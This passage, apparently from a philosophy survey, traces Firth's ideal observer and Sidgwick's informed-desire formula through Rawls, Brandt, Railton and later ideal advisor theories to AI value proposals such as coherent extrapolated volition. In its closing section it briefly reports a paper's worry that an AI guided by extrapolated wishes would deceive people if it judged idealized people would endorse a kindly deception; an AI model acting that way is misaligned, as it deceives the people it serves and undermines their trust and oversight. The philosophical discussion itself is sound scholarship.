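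The comparison with bats is weaker than it looks, because researchers can check their predictions by watching bats and there is no such check for an ideal observer. Choosing Dorothy Day as a model also takes some moral judgment. Kawall can reply that people may be reliable without being able to prove it, which seems reasonable for cases like torture.

Kawall's answer is also hard to combine with Firth's reply to Brandt. If the reactions of well-informed, fair-minded people are good evidence of how ideal observers would react, then lasting disagreement among such people is some evidence that ideal observers would disagree too. If those reactions are poor evidence, the disagreement does not undermine Firth's reply, but it is harder to explain how anyone knows what is right. A defender could say that the evidence is good in easy cases and poor in hard ones, but then the aunt and the neighbour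 may have no way to find out which of them is right in a case like the eviction.

### Whether a dispassionate observer would react at all

In a 1956 commentary, Harrison disagreed with Firth that the observer should be dispassionate. According to Campbell, Harrison noted that sympathy stimulates passion in Smith's spectator, and found this more plausible. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that an ideal moral reaction must come from a passionate being, because passion motivates action and puts ethical decisions within human grasp.

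Firth's definition of "dispassionate" excludes only emotions directed at particular individuals as such. The observer cannot hate this landlord, but he can still react to the eviction, because he can be angry at broken promises and distressed when children lose their home. Someone who is dispassionate in the everyday sense, without strong feelings, might well watch the eviction unmoved.

Love is a harder case because the landlord loves Ruth as the particular person she is. The observer cannot feel anything like this love, although he must picture it as vividly as if he were perceiving it. Jaśtal sees a general conflict between entering fully into everyone's feelings and keeping a stable reaction of one's own. Kawall, drawing on Cynthia Stark, notes that an impartial observer could still approve of someone's favouring their loved ones. But it is unclear whether a being who cannot love anyone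 would react to love as a normal human being does.

That leaves Rankin's point about motivation. Rönnedal argues that, in the version where the relevant reaction is a want, an ideal observer would believe that something ought to be the case only if he wanted it to be. This connects the observer's moral beliefs with his own motivation but not with the aunt's, since she may have no interest in what a hypothetical being would want.

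Taliaferro gives part of an answer in defending a more modest version of the theory. He argues that it would be peculiar for someone to disapprove of an act while believing that she would approve of it if she were impartial, knew more of the relevant facts and understood the feelings of those affected. It would also be peculiar for the aunt to approve while believing that she would disapprove under those conditions. But this gives her a reason to care about how she herself would react, which is closer to Brandt's "if I were an ideal observer" than to Firth's claim about any ideal observer.

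## What later theories of well-being and proposals for AI values took over

From the 1970s onwards, philosophers writing about well-being also asked how people would react with better information, but they asked about a person's own good rather than about right and wrong. One of them, John Rawls, took his answer directly from Sidgwick.

### Rawls and Brandt

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls adapts Sidgwick's formula, crediting him, to the choice of a whole plan of life. For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan they would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each plan. The plan must also satisfy certain principles of rational choice, such as taking the most effective means to one's ends. Rawls also holds that a rational person cares equally about all parts of their life, again citing Sidgwick, who had made this equal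 concern a separate principle of prudence.

Rawls does not correct the aims a person still has after reflection. If the man who counts blades of grass would still choose that life, Rawls accepts that counting grass is his good. Shaver's charge of misreading concerns which of Sidgwick's definitions Rawls adopted, so Shaver assumes that Rawls drew on Sidgwick.

Richard Brandt came to informed desire from moral theory. In the 1950s he criticised Firth's ideal observer and preferred a version that refers to the speaker's own idealized reactions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed that "good" should mean what a person would rationally desire. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person calls the relevant information to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right times. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit him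 as a child might lose the aversion if he kept reminding himself how rarely dogs bite.

Like Sidgwick, Brandt thought that a correct belief may leave desire unchanged until the person imagines the facts vividly. But Sidgwick's person takes in every consequence at a single moment, while Brandt's goes through something like a course of treatment. Brandt also counts only the information available in the person's own time. Don Loeb later objected that such a limit implausibly makes a person's good depend on the science of the day.

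### Railton's informed advisor

Suppose Nora wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the time. A fully informed Nora would already know it and have no desire to look it up, so on Sidgwick's formula looking it up is not part of Nora's good. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, use cinema times to explain why several philosophers turned from what the informed self would want to what it would advise. Philosophers call the mistake the conditional fallacy. It occurs when a definition relies on what someone would want under a certain condition, but meeting that condition changes what they need.

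*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage in which Peter Railton tries to avoid this mistake. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about himself and his circumstances. The resulting person, A+, also never fails to choose effective means to his ends. What is good for A is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position. The informed Nora knows that the actual Nora has no idea when the film starts, so she would want the actual Nora to want to look it up.

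Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) uses this definition to help show how value could belong to the world that the sciences describe. His example, which Zhuang (2025) retells in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, is Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. An informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help, and would want the actual Lonnie to want those instead. Facts about Lonnie's body and situation make this true, whatever he thinks about them. If he drinks clear liquids by chance and feels better, he may come to want them the next time he is ill, even without understanding why they helped. Railton kept the purely factual character of Sidgwick's formula and used it to explain how people discover their own good by trial and error.

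Connie Rosati named these views "ideal advisor" theories in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Muehlhauser and Williamson warn against confusing ideal advisor theories with Firth's ideal observer theory. Nora's advisor is a version of Nora who is concerned with what would be good for her, while Firth's observer is no particular person and reacts to acts without favouring anyone.

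Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton among the philosophers who elaborated or endorsed full-information theories. He credits Mill with helping to inspire these theories through his test of which of two things people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both. Brandt's and Railton's theories clearly resemble Sidgwick's formula, but the list does not show that either of them took the idea from him.

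Turning the informed self into an advisor creates a new problem, because the advisor might not care about the person being advised. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) compares such an advisor to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's desire reflects what would suit him, not what would be good for the neighbour. Railton could require the advisor to be benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, so his definition of a person's good would become circular. His clause about being in the advised person's position partly solves the problem, since an advisor who imagined having to live that person's life would have some stake in it.

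Rosati doubts that the actual person has to care what the advisor wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her advisor needs an empathy that she lacks, so she may not care about the advice. Zhuang raises a similar problem with the example of David, who has no feeling for music now but would love it if fully informed. Zhuang finds it counter-intuitive that going to a festival he would not enjoy is good for him.

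Sobel replies that if someone would like butter pecan ice cream once they tried it, that fact already connects the ice cream to them, whether or not they want it now. This reply works for David if going to the festival would itself awaken his love of music. If he would be bored throughout, an advisor who took his actual condition into account should not send him there.

### Whether one mind could compare every life

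A theory must also explain why the informed self's desires should have authority over the desires people actually have. The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that idealization makes sense only as a way of tracking an independent truth. People replace a watch's battery, for example, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to replace the battery.

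Sobel answers with the example of a test to find which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order so that each taste is accurate, but they don't need to know in advance which flavour should win. Sobel thinks informed desires likewise have authority because they respond to what a thing is really like, whereas an uninformed desire is for the thing as the person falsely imagines it. He quotes Sidgwick's phrase "perfect forecast" to make the point, so Sidgwick's influence is explicit here.

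But this defence assumes that an informed person could have an accurate forecast of every life they might lead, and Sobel himself had denied that. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable. His argument has two premises:

- A person can judge some lives accurately only by experiencing them.
- Experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another as they would otherwise have done.

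In a later article, Sobel illustrates this with first kisses. Someone comparing all the first kisses open to her would have to know what each would be like *as a first kiss*. After several kisses, she could no longer experience another the way someone who had never been kissed would.

The advisor might instead live one life, forget it completely, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Muehlhauser and Williamson summarise Sobel's two objections to this amnesia model. Remembering a life alongside many others may be very unlike living it, so the advisor's final judgment could still be wrong. The process might also drive the advisor insane. A theorist could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but anyone able to do so might be too unlike the actual person to set the standard for that person's good.

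Rosati reaches a similar conclusion by considering the advisor's character. Norlin gives the example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain kind of person. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely from one kind of person to the other that no stable personality would be left to prefer either life.

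If Sobel and Rosati are right, the objection also applies to Sidgwick, because he relies on a comparison of all the lives open to a person to explain what is wrong with the contented pig's life.

Norlin gives the best reply. He points out that Rosati has not shown an ideal advisor to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to puzzles. He then suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing about their options, instead of everything there is to know. He thinks Rosati might accept such a theory, since she herself refers to a person judging under ordinary good conditions, free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

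This is enough for most decisions. The champagne drinker has had both hangovers and clear-headed mornings, and remembering one does not stop him from remembering the other. If no well-informed version of a person could rank two lives, a defender can say that neither is better for that person. This seems plausible for two very different careers, but much less so for the contented pig. If he cannot appreciate any other life, the limited theory provides no comparison that would make his own life worse. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being available, though he did not claim to have answered his own objection.

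### Coherent extrapolated volition

Full-information theories idealize a person's desires to define that person's good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a similar idealization to choose a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

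A comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article outlines how an AI might work this out. The AI would build a model that predicts Fred's decisions and separate the beliefs in the model from the values. It would then replace Fred's beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. The model would now predict that Fred would ask for box B.

Yudkowsky wants to correct more than beliefs. He describes the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had developed further in one another's company. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a desire that would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred he would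 be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The same method would help the alcoholic who wishes he still cared about research, but it has less basis for correcting the desires of the contented pig, who has no such wish.

The further the AI extrapolates, the less certain the result. Yudkowsky proposes three provisional measures:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
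- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present Fred.

Distance bears on Rosati's worry about advisors who are too unlike the people they advise. If people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody can now understand, Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

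The AI would then look for agreement among everyone's extrapolated wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, suggests that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but that people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. Yudkowsky's proposal counts the strength and clarity of wishes as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Blocking an action also takes less agreement than starting one. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should refer the problem to a programmer or shut itself down.

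The treatment of each individual resembles Sidgwick's formula, because it starts from what Fred cares about and asks what he would want if he knew the facts. The requirement of agreement is closer to Firth. If Firth's ideal observers would disagree about the landlord's eviction of his tenant, the eviction is neither right nor wrong, and if extrapolated people would disagree about something, the AI leaves it open. But Firth's observers have no personal ties, whereas Fred's extrapolated self might still favour his own children. Any impartiality has to come from combining many people's wishes, or from people wishing to be more impartial than they are.

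These resemblances do not establish a debt. Muehlhauser and Williamson trace the idea of idealizing someone's preferences back at least to Sidgwick and call Yudkowsky's concept similar, but they do not claim that he got it from Sidgwick. (They also date Sidgwick's formula to 1874, although the first edition does not contain it.)

Several parts of Yudkowsky's proposal have no counterpart in Sidgwick's formula. Sidgwick's formula concerns one person, who gains knowledge and imagination but does not grow up any further. Yudkowsky also lets people's wishes determine how the extrapolation should proceed, so that a person's volition includes only the desires they would want it to include. The AI also has to estimate the result from imperfect evidence.

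Muehlhauser and Williamson think this last difference protects the proposal from some objections to ideal advisor theories. A definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, but a method of estimating it can be useful even if it sometimes errs. They test this against Sobel's arguments, including two about the advisor's point of view. In one, a person's informed self at twenty might give different advice from their informed self at sixty. In the other, an advisor used to perfection might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

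Muehlhauser and Williamson, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggest a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of Fred, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and some of them would vote and bargain on his behalf. Fred at twenty and Fred at sixty would both have a say, and nobody would have to live every life or undergo amnesia. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the members might still look down on Fred's actual life. They also note that choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of his possible lives would drive him insane.

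The parliament is a reasonable way of handling disagreement, but the distinction between defining and estimating protects it less than Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest. If Fred's good is what a fully informed Fred would want, and no fully informed Fred could compare the lives open to him, it is unclear what would make the parliament's vote an accurate estimate. They could adopt another definition of his good, such as happiness, but then the AI might do better to estimate his happiness directly.

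### Sidgwick's and Firth's ideas in recent AI research

AI developers often train their systems on what people actually choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) connects this practice with revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people value from their choices. In Sidgwick's terms, such choices are evidence only of apparent good.

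*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues against copying people's choices in a way that resembles Sidgwick's case against actual desire. People sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though they agree that preferences should not run in a circle. An AI that imitated them would reproduce this mistake and fail to serve their interests. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should help people flourish, includes both informed desires and the desires people wish they had in its account of a good life.

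Two other works draw more directly on the ideal advisor tradition. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends "ideal preference theories of value" as a promising basis for the ethics of advanced AI. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Railton in asking whether AI systems themselves could have well-being. It describes the theory that something is good for you if your informed self would advise you to want it, but treats the choice between actual and idealized desires as irrelevant to its question, since an AI with actual desires could also have idealized ones. The choice would still matter for judging how well such an AI was doing.

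Recent critics of coherent extrapolated volition disagree about what is wrong with it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also proposes replacing observed preferences with an idealized target, but objects to making what humanity would want the only test of correctness. Under that test, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealized people would endorse a kindly deception. The paper therefore proposes minimum requirements for accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that extrapolated wishes could not override. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the more basic assumption that humanity has a single hidden goal for an AI to discover. Yudkowsky provided for the AI to shut down safely if people's extrapolated wishes did not agree, but people would then go without the help he wanted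 it to give.

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's *The artificial moral advisor* (2018), which *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) cites, proposes an AI advisor modelled on Firth's ideal observer. The software would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would base its advice on each user's own moral principles. The aunt and the neighbour could therefore receive opposite advice about the eviction, which is the kind of relativism Firth designed his theory to avoid. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) makes a related proposal based on Smith, suggesting that an AI could give more knowledge and a wider view to the spectator people consult within themselves.

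In *Meta-ethics and AI*, which lists Firth's article in its references, Lu (2026) asks what it would take for an AI to have its own ethics. Lu requires that the AI can work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. Unlike Firth's observer, which needs normal human emotions, the AI does not have to have feelings.
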